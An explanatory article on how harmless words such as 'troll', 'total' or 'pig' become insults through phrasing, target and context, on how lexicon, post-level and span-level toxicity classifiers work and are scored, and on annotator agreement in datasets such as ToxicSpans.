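# How harmless words become toxic in context, and why toxicity classifiers miss it

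## What does it mean for a harmless word to become toxic?

Some words are harmless in most sentences and insulting in a few, which makes it hard for people and programs to find the comments that drive others away from online discussions. In *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5*, Rusert (2021) examined the mistakes of a program that marks toxic words in news comments. One comment began "Total rubbish!" and another read "See a shrink you pathetic troll." Human annotators, whose labels are used to train and test such programs, had marked "total rubbish" and "pathetic troll". The program marked only "rubbish" and "pathetic". On its own, "total" means a sum and "troll" a creature from folk tales, but in these phrases both words are part of an insult.

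### What counts as toxic

In this field, "toxic" usually means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it in almost those words. Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's closing date, but the definition remains in the large collections of comments that researchers have labelled with it.

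Several related terms are narrower than "toxic". Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the manual for a moderation service, roughly defines an insult as a negative or inflammatory remark about a person or group, and profanity as obscene or vulgar language, with or without a target. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a group protected for a trait such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, or at people for belonging to one. Under that definition "pathetic troll" is an insult but not hate speech, and HateCheck lists "You make me sick", said to an individual, among its non-hateful examples. Researchers use "abusive" and "offensive" more loosely, as umbrella terms, though *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reserves "abusive" for language with a strong element of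 intention.

Datasets and papers define toxicity differently. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, use "toxic" for insults, hate speech, identity attacks and profanity alike. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, restrict it to hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. They object to studies that count every text with a swear word as toxic, and give "you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful" as a counterexample. That sentence would probably count as toxic under the guidelines of MuTox, a speech dataset, which include profanity and pornographic language as such (reproduced in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, 2024). *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French dataset, counts content as toxic if it can cause the reader distress, which depends on the author's intent,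 the context and the audience.

A classifier's published definition of toxicity can differ from the one used to label its training data. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the labelling instructions let raters call a comment toxic on either ground alone, so the program learned from a broader definition than the one its users read. Definitions also differ between datasets. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) repeats an earlier finding that each dataset has its own "flavor" of hate speech, and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still names inconsistent categories as an obstacle to merging datasets. A program's score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about its score on another.

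### Four cases

Words and toxicity can come apart in both directions, which gives four cases:

- a word that is toxic in nearly every use: "You're an idiot."
- a word that is toxic only in some uses: "useless", said of a person and not of a smartphone
- a toxic sentence with no toxic word: "Religious people no longer have a place in this country."
- a swear word in a harmless sentence: "Sh\*t, I forgot my keys."

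"Idiot" is among the most frequent words in the toxic passages that Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues collected for a research competition (*SemEval-2021 Task 5*, 2021). The "useless" example comes from *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (Vargas, Góes and colleagues, 2021), in which three annotators sorted 1,000 offensive expressions from Brazilian Instagram comments by whether the offence depends on context. According to *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (2021), the annotators asked whether a term has a pejorative connotation in most of its uses or only in special contexts. They classed "crazy" and "illiterate" as context-dependent.

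Toxicity is called implicit when no word in the text is toxic by itself. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes two degrees of it. A writer may plainly assert something harmful in ordinary words, as in the sentence about religious people, or may state one thing and imply another. Implicit toxicity differs only slightly from the toxic use of a word like "troll", since "troll" is not toxic by itself either. The practical difference is that an annotator can point to "troll" as the offending word, but can't point to any one word in the sentence about religious people.

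Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, matched three collections of tweets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. In AbuseEval, which has 14,100 tweets, 2,163 of the 2,927 abusive tweets contained no listed word. Of the 2,054 tweets that did contain one, 583 were neither abusive nor offensive. These counts do not measure how often ordinary words turn toxic, because the 2,163 can include tweets with unlisted insults, such as "useless", as well as tweets with no insulting word at all. The proportions also vary widely between collections. In Davidson, another of the three, all but 22 of the 1,430 abusive tweets contained a listed word.

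### The layers of context

A word's most immediate context is the phrase it appears in. "Total" is part of an insult in "total rubbish" but refers to a sum in "total cost". The next level of context is the target, meaning the person, group or thing that a statement is about or addressed to. Röttger and colleagues include the harmless sentence "All cocktails like these are vile" as a contrast to the same sentence about a social group.

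The conversation matters because a reply may be irony or banter between friends. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) compared labels for the same tweets with and without the surrounding conversation. Annotators labeled 18% of the tweets abusive when they couldn't read the conversation, and 10% when they could.

The widest layer of context is the community and what its members know. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that a British word for a cigarette is a slur in American usage. A slur that is an attack when an outsider uses it can also show solidarity among insiders. Readers can also use background knowledge to recognize an insult that the writer leaves unstated. In the Brazilian comments that Vargas and colleagues studied, "go back to the cage" suggests that the writer is calling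 someone a thief.

Other papers divide context differently. Schouten and colleagues distinguish discourse, situational and cultural context. Berezin and colleagues list five kinds: the surrounding text, the situation, the participants' intentions and shared knowledge, the culture, and the participants' prior relationship.

Berezin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that toxicity is a property of an event in which a text reaches an audience in some context, never of the text itself. Each event has a degree of perceived norm violation, ν, and a degree of resulting stress in the audience, σ, both between 0 and 1. Toxicity is a function of the two, such as the product ν·σ, that is zero when either is zero and never falls when either rises. A vicious message in Chinese therefore has a toxicity of about zero if its recipient can't read Chinese, however hostile its author. The proposal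 explains well why the same words can be banter in one place and abuse in another. It is much harder to apply to archived comments, whose readers nobody observed, and Berezin and colleagues concede that the audience and its reactions may be unknown. In most datasets the annotators stand in for the audience, and they often see the comment without the conversation around it.

### Three kinds of program

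A lexicon is a list of words that a program treats as toxic wherever they occur, sometimes with a score for each. The program returns the words in a text that match the list, or the total of their scores. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to build a lexicon. Experts can write the list by hand, a program can collect the words that annotators marked in earlier comments, or a program can select words by how often they occur in toxic and in harmless comments. Vargas and colleagues weight the counts before passing them to a classifier. In their simplest scheme for offensive language, each occurrence of a word that is offensive in nearly every use counts 2, and each occurrence of a context-dependent word counts 1. "Useless" therefore adds 1 to a comment whether the comment is about a person or a smartphone.

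A post-level classifier gives a whole text one toxicity label or score, without identifying which words were responsible. Perspective API and Google Cloud's service both work this way. Google Cloud's service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 16 categories, including "Toxic", "Insult" and "Profanity". Each number estimates how likely the text is to belong in the category, not how severe it is, and Google Cloud warns that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up". The website's owner chooses the score above which the program flags a comment. General-purpose language models can do the same job from written instructions. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and other models the same question that human raters of news comments had answered, with the choices "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic".

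A span-level classifier also takes in a text, but it returns the locations of any toxic spans. A toxic span is an unbroken stretch of text that annotators or a program mark as responsible for the toxicity. Programs usually report it as character positions counted from zero. For "What a jerk!" the right answer is 7, 8, 9 and 10, the positions of the four letters of "jerk". Spans tend to be short, with a median of one word in the data of Atil and colleagues. The right answer can also be an empty set. In the dataset of Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, earlier raters had found every comment toxic, but about 5,000 of the 11,000 comments have no span that a majority of annotators marked. In some of those comments no particular word is responsible, and in others the annotators disagreed.

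### Counting the errors

Researchers judge all three kinds of program with the same measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are toxic. Recall (R) is the share of toxic items that the program flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

In "See a shrink you pathetic troll", the annotators marked "pathetic" and "troll" as toxic. If we score by word, a program that marks only "pathetic" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A program that marks all six words has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/6, so its F1 is 0.50. The 2021 competition counted characters instead of words. By that method, a program that marks only "rubbish" when the correct answer is "total rubbish" finds 7 of the 13 characters, including the space, for a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70.

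For a comment without a toxic span, F1 is 1 if the program marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Rusert's program scored 0 on "I always knew you were a dirty cop" because it marked "dirty", while the annotators' majority had marked no word.

A post-level classifier labels whole texts, and its precision and recall depend on what the dataset's builders counted as toxic. Flagging every AbuseEval tweet that contains a word from Yin and Zubiaga's lists would detect abuse with a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.26, calculated from their counts. If tweets that are offensive but not abusive also count as hits, the same lists give a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.32.

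### What the errors cost

When a classifier misses a toxic item (a false negative), the target remains exposed, and Berezin and colleagues write that the abuse can escalate or turn into a coordinated campaign. When it flags a harmless item (a false positive), it can remove legitimate speech or discourage people from taking part. The same program can harm the same people through both errors. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers on Perspective API, report that it misses implicit hate while over-flagging reclaimed slurs, African American English and LGBTQIA+ content. Some developers have also used Perspective's scores to filter training data for language models. This removes the over-flagged text, and the resulting models handle those communities' speech less well.

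Span-level errors also make moderators' work harder. The toxicity of a long comment may come from one or two words, and highlighting them saves the moderator from searching the whole text. A misplaced highlight draws the moderator's attention to the wrong words. One comment in Rusert's sample quoted the claim that Trump was up to the task and replied "LMAO, you are an idiot". The program marked part of "idiot" but also the name "Trump", which had appeared in many toxic comments in its training data. A hurried moderator could easily mistake the political content for the offensive part.

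## How does a phrase or a target turn a neutral word into an insult?

English speakers can turn a neutral word into an insult in several ways, each easiest to see by comparing two sentences that differ in one feature. Real insults often combine several of these ways, as in "You pathetic troll", which applies a noun to a person, addresses that person directly and adds an adjective that makes the judgement harsher.

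### Applying a noun to a person

The noun "pig" becomes an insult only when a speaker applies it to someone it does not literally describe. "He is a pig," said of a man, attributes to him qualities that people associate with pigs, such as greed. The noun is harmless in "He keeps a pig" and "The animal in the end stall is a pig" because it refers to an actual pig. The second of these sentences also uses "is", so that word does not produce the insult by itself.

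*Términos neutros usados como peyorativos* (Zerbudis, 2024) uses the philosopher John Searle's theory of metaphor to explain how a listener can understand the sentence "That surgeon is a butcher". The listener knows that the surgeon is not a butcher, but assumes that the speaker is trying to say something true and relevant. The listener therefore thinks of the stereotype of a butcher, which may include traits that real butchers lack, and keeps the traits that could apply to a surgeon. The sentence then means that the surgeon cuts into patients brutally. The same steps applied to "That editor is a butcher" lead to a complaint about cuts to a manuscript, so the insult depends on the target as well as on the noun.

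Sometimes a word used as an insult can also be read literally. Castroviejo, Fraser and Vicente (2020), in *More on pejorative language*, give the example "Hubert is a Nazi". It can mean that Hubert belongs to the Nazi movement, or only that he has traits people associate with Nazis. They quote a forum user who wrote "I'm such a nazi" about keeping discussions in order.

In Spanish, the grammar often distinguishes the two readings. "Antonia es portera" means that Antonia works as a doorwoman. "Antonio es una portera" means that Antonio is a gossip, and it differs by adding the article "una" and applying a feminine noun to a man. In English, both readings of "Hubert is a Nazi" look the same, so readers need to know something about Hubert to tell which is meant. "You are such a child" is an insult only to someone who is no longer a child, so readers need to know who is being addressed. A program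 given only the sentence may have no way to get this information.

### Addressing someone directly

"Reader!" is how an old-fashioned novelist might address the audience. "You reader!" sounds like a complaint, although the only new word is "you".

Potts and Roeper (2006), in *The narrowing acquisition path*, analyse phrases like "you fool" as expressive, meaning that the speaker vents a feeling about the addressee instead of stating a proposition. "That's not true" is a sensible reply to "You are a fool" but an odd one to "You fool!" Corver (2008), in *Uniformity and diversity in the syntax of evaluative vocatives*, notes that speakers of some languages say the equivalent of "your idiot!", and argues that all versions of the pattern share the underlying grammar of a possessive phrase.

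Most uses of the pattern are hostile, though people also say "you angel". *Inherent linguistic impoliteness* (Van Olmen, Andersson and Culpeper, 2023) analysed examples from large collections of Dutch, English and Polish text. *Conventionalized impoliteness in English and Polish* (Van Olmen and Andersson) reports that 75% of the 200 English examples and 92% of the 200 Polish ones were impolite, judging by surrounding text such as threats and angry replies. Another 12% of the English examples and 4% of the Polish ones had a negative noun but were banter or sexual talk. A word of praise can also be a taunt. In one English example, soldiers driving past a school shouted "Come out, you heroes" at the children.

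These counts cannot separate the effect of "you" from the effect of the nouns, because the most common nouns in the English sample were words like "idiot" and "bastard". Van Olmen and Andersson therefore gave a questionnaire to 52 students who were native English speakers and 98 who were native Polish speakers. The students imagined that someone addressed them with a noun, either alone or after "you", and rated the speaker from 1 (very impolite) to 7 (very polite), with 4 meaning neither polite nor impolite. They had no other information about the situation.

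| Type of noun | English, noun alone | English, with "you" | Polish, noun alone | Polish, with "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ("moron") | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Positive ("angel") | 5.58 | 5.94 | 5.96 | 6.00 |
| Neutral ("reader") | 4.33 | 3.62 | 5.18 | 3.61 |
| Invented ("sprim") | 3.45 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 2.96 |
| Object ("bottle") | 3.48 | 2.97 | 3.07 | 2.90 |

Adding "you" before neutral nouns moved them from the polite side of the scale to the impolite side in both languages. It made no difference to "moron", and in English it made "angel" slightly more polite, so the word does not add a fixed amount of hostility. Van Olmen and Andersson's explanation is that people take any noun after "you" as a judgement of the addressee. When the noun doesn't indicate whether the judgement is good or bad, people rely on their experience of the pattern, which is mostly of insults.

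The effect in English is small, as 3.62 is less than half a point below the middle of the scale. Participants also found neutral nouns after "you" unnatural, rating them 2.05 out of 7 on average for how well-formed they sounded. Commenters are more likely to write "you stupid cyclist" than "you cyclist", and "stupid" is already insulting without the pattern. The experiment is more relevant to words with both a harmless and an insulting use, such as "troll" and "pig". If even "reader" sounds slightly insulting after "you", these words probably sound more so, though the questionnaire did not include them.

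### Adding an intensifier

In "an enormous pianist", the adjective describes the person's size, but in "an enormous idiot" it usually describes how idiotic the person is, because idiocy comes in degrees. Castroviejo and colleagues use this difference, which earlier linguists had noticed, as a test for nouns that express a judgement. Spanish speakers can call someone an "enormous" doorwoman to mean an enormous gossip.

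"Total" works similarly. It strengthens a judgement, but the noun determines whether the judgement is positive or negative, so "a total genius" is praise and "total rubbish" is an insult. "True" is less predictable. Castroviejo and colleagues point out that "Julio is a true salesman" can praise or criticize Julio, depending on what the speaker thinks of salesmen.

This helps explain why the annotators in the 2021 competition marked the whole of "total rubbish" as toxic. Deleting "total" leaves a milder insult, while deleting "rubbish" leaves no insult at all. Someone who marks only the words necessary for the insult would leave out "total", but someone who marks every word that contributes to it would include it.

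Swear words are often intensifiers too. In *Why Swear?*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) collected 7,800 tweets containing 8,524 vulgar words and had seven people label the function of each word. The most common function was emphasis, at 29.8%, followed by expressing an emotion, at 24.8%. Only 15.2% expressed aggression towards the person or group the tweet was about. The word "ass" was aggressive in 116 of its 747 uses and emphatic in 222, as in "today is a good ass day". "F\*\*\*ing" served as emphasis about 85% of the time, as in "you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful", where it strengthens a compliment. The labels are only moderately reliable. The annotators often confused emphasis with emotion, and in about a tenth of cases no label won a majority, so one of the researchers decided.

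### Turning an adjective into a noun

"Gay people like this show" is neutral for most readers, but "The gays like this show" sounds disparaging, even though it makes the same claim about the same people. *Illegal is not a Noun* (Palmer, Robinson and Phillips, 2017) calls such uses pejorative nominalizations. A nominalization is a word from another word class used as a noun.

Their explanation builds on the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's account of nouns. An adjective describes one of a person's characteristics, while a noun puts the person into a category, and people associate categories with stereotypes. Describing someone as "blonde" mentions their hair colour, but "a blonde" also suggests the stereotype of being dumb and sexy. Palmer and colleagues argue that the noun may also leave out the person's humanity. "Woman" means an adult human who is female, while "female" gives only the sex and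 could apply to a lizard. They quote a 2015 television interview in which the speaker wanted a president who was "a man not a female", instead of pairing "man" with "woman" or "male" with "female".

Not every noun of this kind is disparaging. "The poor", for example, is standard English and has no plural ending. According to Palmer and colleagues, the word becomes disparaging when speakers treat it as an ordinary noun and say "a poor" or "the poors".

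They tested the idea on two collections of text. For the first, a linguistics student spent months gathering examples of "female", "gay", "illegal" and "poor" from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, political debates and other sources, searching topics where disparaging uses were likely. This collection contains 2,113 uses of the four words, each labelled by an expert annotator. She labelled 66.8% of the 1,649 noun uses pejorative, 13.0% satirical, 10.9% uncertain and 9.3% non-pejorative. She labelled 0.5% of the 410 adjective uses pejorative and 99.0% non-pejorative.

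The student had searched for pejorative nouns, so the percentages don't show how common such uses are in general. The labels also depend on the annotator. Two more linguistics students labelled 121 of the examples. One agreed with the first annotator 86% of the time and the other 72%. The student with the lower agreement found 84 pejorative uses where the first annotator had found 54, apparently from judging the whole passage and not just the word.

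The second collection is a fairer test. Palmer and colleagues took 800 recent tweets, 200 for each word. A program classified the word as a noun in half of them and as an adjective in the other half. Five crowd workers then judged whether the word had a positive, negative or neutral meaning in each tweet. A majority chose "negative" for 51.0% of the nouns and 33.5% of the adjectives.

The gap between nouns and adjectives is much smaller here, at 17.5 percentage points instead of 66. Some of the difference must come from how the student collected the first set. The crowd workers also seem to have ignored the instruction to rate the word and not the tweet. They rated "gays" negative in a sarcastic tweet about "a group of gays supporting muslims", where Palmer and colleagues saw nothing pejorative in the noun. This kind of mistake makes adjectives in angry tweets look negative, which hides some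 of the noun's effect, but it can also make nouns look worse than they are. The evidence supports a real difference between the two forms, but the noun is not always an insult. One of the non-pejorative examples was "marriage for gays", in a Reddit comment about equal rights.

Sometimes the noun does not refer to a person. One tweet in the first collection begins "An illegal went off on the ground" and is about a firework. It uses the same grammatical form as insults to immigrants and differs only in its target.

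The form is at least easy for a program to look for. Grammar taggers, which label parts of speech, often mistake "a gay" for an adjective with its noun missing. Palmer and colleagues wrote a filter that finds such sequences and relabels the last word as a noun. They ran it on about 16,000 tweets from a hate speech dataset and kept only the words that also occurred there in the plural. The 43 words left included "blacks", "immigrants" and "blondes", but also "rights", "news" and "finals". The filter can suggest candidates, but a person has to sort them.

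### Comparing people to animals and rubbish

The word "rat" means an animal in "There is a rat in the kitchen", but in "There is a rat on the committee" it insults a person, most likely for disloyalty. The meaning shifts from literal to figurative, as it does in "He is a pig". Animal words are so common in insults that psychologists have studied them separately.

Animal names can offend partly because of an old ranking of living things. The Conversation's *Why it's so offensive when we call people animals* (2017) describes the "great chain of being", which places humans one step above animals for their supposedly unique powers of reason and self-control. Calling people animals moves them down a step. The ranking can't be the whole explanation, though, because many animal comparisons are affectionate, like the animal names parents use for their children, or flattering, like "eagle eye".

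Haslam, Loughnan and Sun examined why some animal metaphors are more offensive than others in two studies, published in 2011 as *Beastly* and summarized in *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016). In the first study, participants rated 40 common animal metaphors for offensiveness and for the character traits they imply. They also rated how much they disliked each animal, how genetically different it is from humans, and how much someone using the metaphor sees the target as less than human. On average, the metaphors implied that a person was depraved, disagreeable and unintelligent.

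Two ratings were the main predictors of offensiveness: dislike of the animal, and the impression that the speaker sees the target as less than human. The two were not strongly related, so Haslam and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of highly offensive animal metaphor. "Rat", "pig" and "leech" liken a person to a creature that people find repulsive. "Ape" and "dog" refer to animals that people don't particularly despise, but the words place the target below other humans. Haslam and colleagues speculate that the first kind rests on disgust and the second on degradation.

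In the second study, participants read a scenario in which one person uses an animal metaphor about another. The researchers wrote 24 versions, varying the speaker's tone (hostile or joking), the target's gender and whether the target belonged to the speaker's own group. Participants found the metaphor more offensive when the tone was hostile, when the target was a woman and when the target belonged to another group. Across the versions, offensiveness closely followed how strongly participants thought the speaker was denying the target's human qualities.

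The second study is especially relevant to comment moderation because the same metaphor became more or less offensive depending on things the comment itself may not show. A reader of "you dog" on a news site often can't tell whether the tone is friendly or whether the two people know each other. The participants read a description of the tone, so the study measures how much such information matters when people have it, not how well they can guess it from text.

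"Rubbish", "trash" and "garbage" work in a similar way. "The bin is full of rubbish" is literal, while "Your article is rubbish" means that the article is worthless. The *Beastly* studies covered only animals, but worthlessness was among the negative judgements that animal metaphors conveyed, and disgust seems a natural explanation for waste words too. Unlike animal words, waste words are often applied to things. "Your article is rubbish" attacks the writing and only indirectly its author, whereas "You are rubbish" attacks the person. A moderator who allows harsh criticism of ideas but not of people would treat the two sentences differently.

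### Is the insult in the word or in the act?

Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a neutral word used as an insult takes on a second meaning, or keeps its ordinary meaning and leaves the listener to infer the insult. Much of the recent debate is about "gitano", the Spanish word for a Romani person. Some Spanish speakers, including Romani people, use it neutrally, but others use it to call someone a thief or a liar.

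Castroviejo and colleagues argue that the insulting use of "gitano" is a second, established meaning of the word. They compare it with "beer", which names a substance in "I drank beer" and a serving in "I drank a beer". Speakers know both uses and don't have to work out one from the other. One piece of evidence is that "gitano" as an insult brings to mind the same stereotypical vices by default, whoever says it, while "very German" may mean stubborn on one occasion and efficient on another. The dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy also lists the insulting sense, which its editors labelled pejorative in 2014 after protests from the Romani community.

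Their other evidence is grammatical. Spanish has a phrase equivalent to "that idiot of a brother-in-law", which accepts nouns that express a judgement. "Gitano" fits into it in the insulting sense, but "médico" ("doctor") doesn't. If listeners only inferred the insult from a neutral word, it would be surprising for "gitano" to fit the phrase as "idiot" does.

Zerbudis replies that "gitano" and "portera" need no special meaning, because the steps that explain "That surgeon is a butcher" explain them too. His account also predicts that people rarely direct these insults at actual members of the group, which both sides observe. A listener who knows that Antonio is not a doorwoman has a reason to look for another interpretation, but usually has no such reason when the word is used about a real doorwoman.

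He also finds counterexamples to the grammatical test. Castroviejo and colleagues list the Spanish words for "truck driver" and "teenager" as insults, but both sound wrong to him in the "idiot of a brother-in-law" phrase. They also say the phrase excludes slurs, but some slurs sound acceptable to him. *What are particularistic pejoratives?* (2026) extends this general approach to words that mock people for personal attributes, and attributes the insult to the social stigmas and expectations that speakers exploit.

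The two positions overlap. Zerbudis accepts that, at least for some words, a metaphor can become so familiar that the insult turns into a second meaning. Castroviejo and colleagues accept that many English examples, such as "child" and "girl", lack a stereotype as stable as that of "gitano". They still disagree about how established the insulting meaning of a given word is. "Weasel" for a sneaky person is familiar enough to need little reasoning, whereas someone who hears "you walnut" for the first time has to guess what it means. This matters for software because a dictionary can list a familiar insulting sense but not an insult that someone has just made up.

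They also agree that these insults can have two targets. Telling a boy "You are such a girl" insults him and also implies something bad about girls. According to Castroviejo and colleagues, the second insult remains even when the sentence is negated. In the pejorative sense, "Manuel is not a gitano" denies that Manuel is a thief or a liar but still presents Romani people as thieves and liars. A program that checks only for an attack on the person in the sentence would miss the insult to the group.

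Some scholars go further and define an insult by its effect, much as Berezin and colleagues define toxicity. Bączkowska (2021), in *You're too thick to change the station*, cites the view that an utterance is an insult only if the target feels insulted. In her own study of Twitter, she calls utterances that fail this test "attempted insults", whatever the speaker intended. She concedes that nobody can fully know the target's mind, which is also a drawback of Berezin and colleagues' definition.

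The questionnaire about "you" is hard to reconcile with either extreme. Participants rated "you sprim" as impolite although "sprim" is meaningless, so the insult can't have come from the noun's meaning. They were also given no speaker, relationship or reaction, so it can't have come from a particular act. Part of the effect comes from using a made-up word for a person, since "sprim" alone also scored below 4. But in English the rating fell further with "you", which suggests that some of the hostility comes from the phrase pattern. Van Olmen and colleagues similarly argue that speakers learn through repeated experience to associate the pattern with insults, and that the association is strong but never complete. On this view, an insulting reading is the default, but other information can override it.

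### The example of "troll"

The mechanisms are easier to follow when the word stays the same. In the following series only its surroundings change:

1. "The troll lives under the bridge."
2. "He trolls the comment section every night."
3. "I think this account is a troll."
4. "You troll!"
5. "See a shrink you pathetic troll."

The first sentence is about a creature from folklore and insults nobody. In the second, "trolls" is a verb for provoking people online. Bączkowska lists trolling with cyberbullying and flaming as a term for a kind of behaviour. The second sentence is critical of the man, but it describes something he does and could stop doing.

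The third sentence describes a kind of person instead of a behaviour. Palmer and colleagues studied adjectives, not verbs, but their explanation fits here too. "He trolled us once" reports an episode, while "He is a troll" puts him in a category with a bad reputation. It is still a factual claim, and a user might make it in a report to a moderator. Whether it is toxic depends on the purpose and the tone. "Don't feed the trolls" uses the noun in the same sense, to advise people to ignore provocation.

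"You troll!" drops the factual claim and mainly expresses the writer's contempt. "Troll" already has a negative sense here, so "you" may add little to its force, judging by the ratings for "moron". But "you" identifies the target and makes the folklore reading unlikely. The fifth sentence adds "pathetic", which is insulting on its own, and advice to see a psychiatrist, so the reader now has several independent signs that the comment is hostile.

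No single sign is decisive. A reader who knows only the folklore creature could still work out that "You troll!" is an insult, because trolls are ugly and not human, much as listeners do with "pig". A reader who knows the online sense doesn't need that reasoning. A teacher casting a school play can tell a child "You're a troll" without insulting anyone, because the noun then literally describes the child's part.

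## Do people agree on which words carry the toxicity?

Readers can agree that "See a shrink you pathetic troll" is toxic and still highlight different words. One may mark only "troll", another "pathetic troll", and another the whole sentence. Researchers score a program that marks toxic words by comparing its answers with people's, so they need to combine several people's highlights into one correct answer. How they combine them matters most for words like "total", which strengthen an insult without being insulting on their own.

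### Building ToxicSpans

In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) presented the ToxicSpans dataset, which also supplied the comments for the 2021 competition. They started from Civil Comments, a public collection of more than a million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had already rated each comment as a whole, and about 30,000 comments were toxic according to at least half of their raters. The researchers randomly selected about 11,000 of these toxic comments and hired new crowd workers to find the toxic words.

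The new raters highlighted anything that met the usual definition of toxicity and decided how long to make each highlight. They also labelled each highlight as an insult, a threat, an identity-based attack, profanity or other toxicity. The researchers asked for these labels mainly to keep the raters engaged, and later merged the categories. A rater who thought that the comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it needed highlighting, ticked a box and highlighted nothing.

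The number of raters per comment is uncertain. The 2022 paper gives three. Pavlopoulos and colleagues wrote in their earlier account of the competition that they employed seven per comment, but that some comments had as few as two. The 2022 paper also reports 59,486 paid judgements, or about 5.4 per comment, which fits the earlier account better, though some of those judgements may have been on quiz questions. In both accounts, a character counts as toxic only if more than half of the comment's raters highlighted it.

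### Putting characters to a vote

Suppose that three raters read the invented comment "What a total clown!" Anna highlights "total clown", while Ben and Carla highlight only "clown".

| Part of the comment | Anna | Ben | Carla | Share of raters | Toxic in the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What a" | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| "total" | marked | – | – | 1/3 | no |
| "clown" | marked | marked | marked | 1 | yes |

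The answer key therefore contains characters 13 to 17, the five letters of "clown". It leaves out "total", although that word makes the insult harsher. One more vote would have kept it in, and "total" must have had enough votes in the phrase "total rubbish" in the competition data.

The voting rule applies equally to all words, but it tends to keep only the most insulting ones. Nearly everyone who sees an insult here will mark "clown", but only raters who highlight more of the text will mark "total". This may be one reason most spans in the competition's training data are single words.

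Voting can also leave the answer key empty. If the comment were "You clown, go back to the circus", Anna might highlight "clown", Ben might highlight "go back to the circus" and Carla might tick the box for the whole comment. All three find the comment toxic, but no character gets two votes.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two raters agree is misleading when most of a comment is harmless, because they will agree about the harmless part almost whatever they do. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the share of characters that two raters treated alike, p_o, with the share they would have treated alike by chance, p_e, if each had highlighted the same number of characters in random places:

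κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

"What a total clown!" has 19 characters. Anna highlighted 11 of them, counting the space, and Ben highlighted 5. They treated 13 characters alike, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.68. Chance alone would give 0.46, so their kappa is 0.41. Ben and Carla have a kappa of 1, and the average kappa over the three pairs is 0.61.

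If the same phrase appeared in a comment of 208 characters, the average length in ToxicSpans, Anna and Ben would agree on 97% of the characters. They would agree on 93% by chance, so their kappa would still be only 0.61. Two annotators can therefore have a kappa of about 0.6 even if they disagree about only one adjective.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) uses the same scale but is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and researchers can adjust it to give partial credit for overlapping highlights. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024), who built the *AustroTox* dataset of comments from an Austrian newspaper's forum, cite 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions when raters follow strict guidelines. Their annotators reached 0.49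 on whether a comment was offensive.

Both measures become unstable when raters rarely use a category, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that they often disagreed. Four annotators labelled 158 segments of Punjabi songs for *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026). Their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.65 for toxicity but about zero for casteism, which appeared in very few segments.

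For ToxicSpans, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement on 87 randomly chosen comments, with five raters each. The average kappa was 0.48 on all 87 comments, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority of raters found toxic, and 0.65 on the 31 that all five found toxic.

These differences are partly due to how kappa is calculated. When one rater highlights nothing and another highlights anything, even a single short word, their kappa is exactly 0, so comments whose toxicity is in dispute lower the average. The 65% figure is the best measure of how well people agree on where the toxicity is once they agree that it is there, but it comes from only 31 comments, which were probably the clearest cases.

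Agreement varies widely across other datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an alpha of 0.49 for highlighted words in HateXplain, an English hate speech dataset with three annotators per post, and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain, a Portuguese one with two expert annotators. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for toxic words in Urdu, so low agreement is not inevitable.

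### Why thousands of comments have no agreed span

Roughly 5,000 comments in ToxicSpans have no agreed span, and some of them are implicitly toxic. One complains that people from Portland are moving to California and ruining the culture, and no particular word makes it hostile.

Other comments probably have no marked spans because too few raters highlighted the same words. "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has an empty answer key in the competition data, even though "despicable piece of trash" is plainly insulting. Its raters may have highlighted different parts, or some may have ticked a box instead of highlighting anything. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also report mistakes that competitors found in the data, including toxic words missing from the answer key and insults marked in one place but not another in the same comment.

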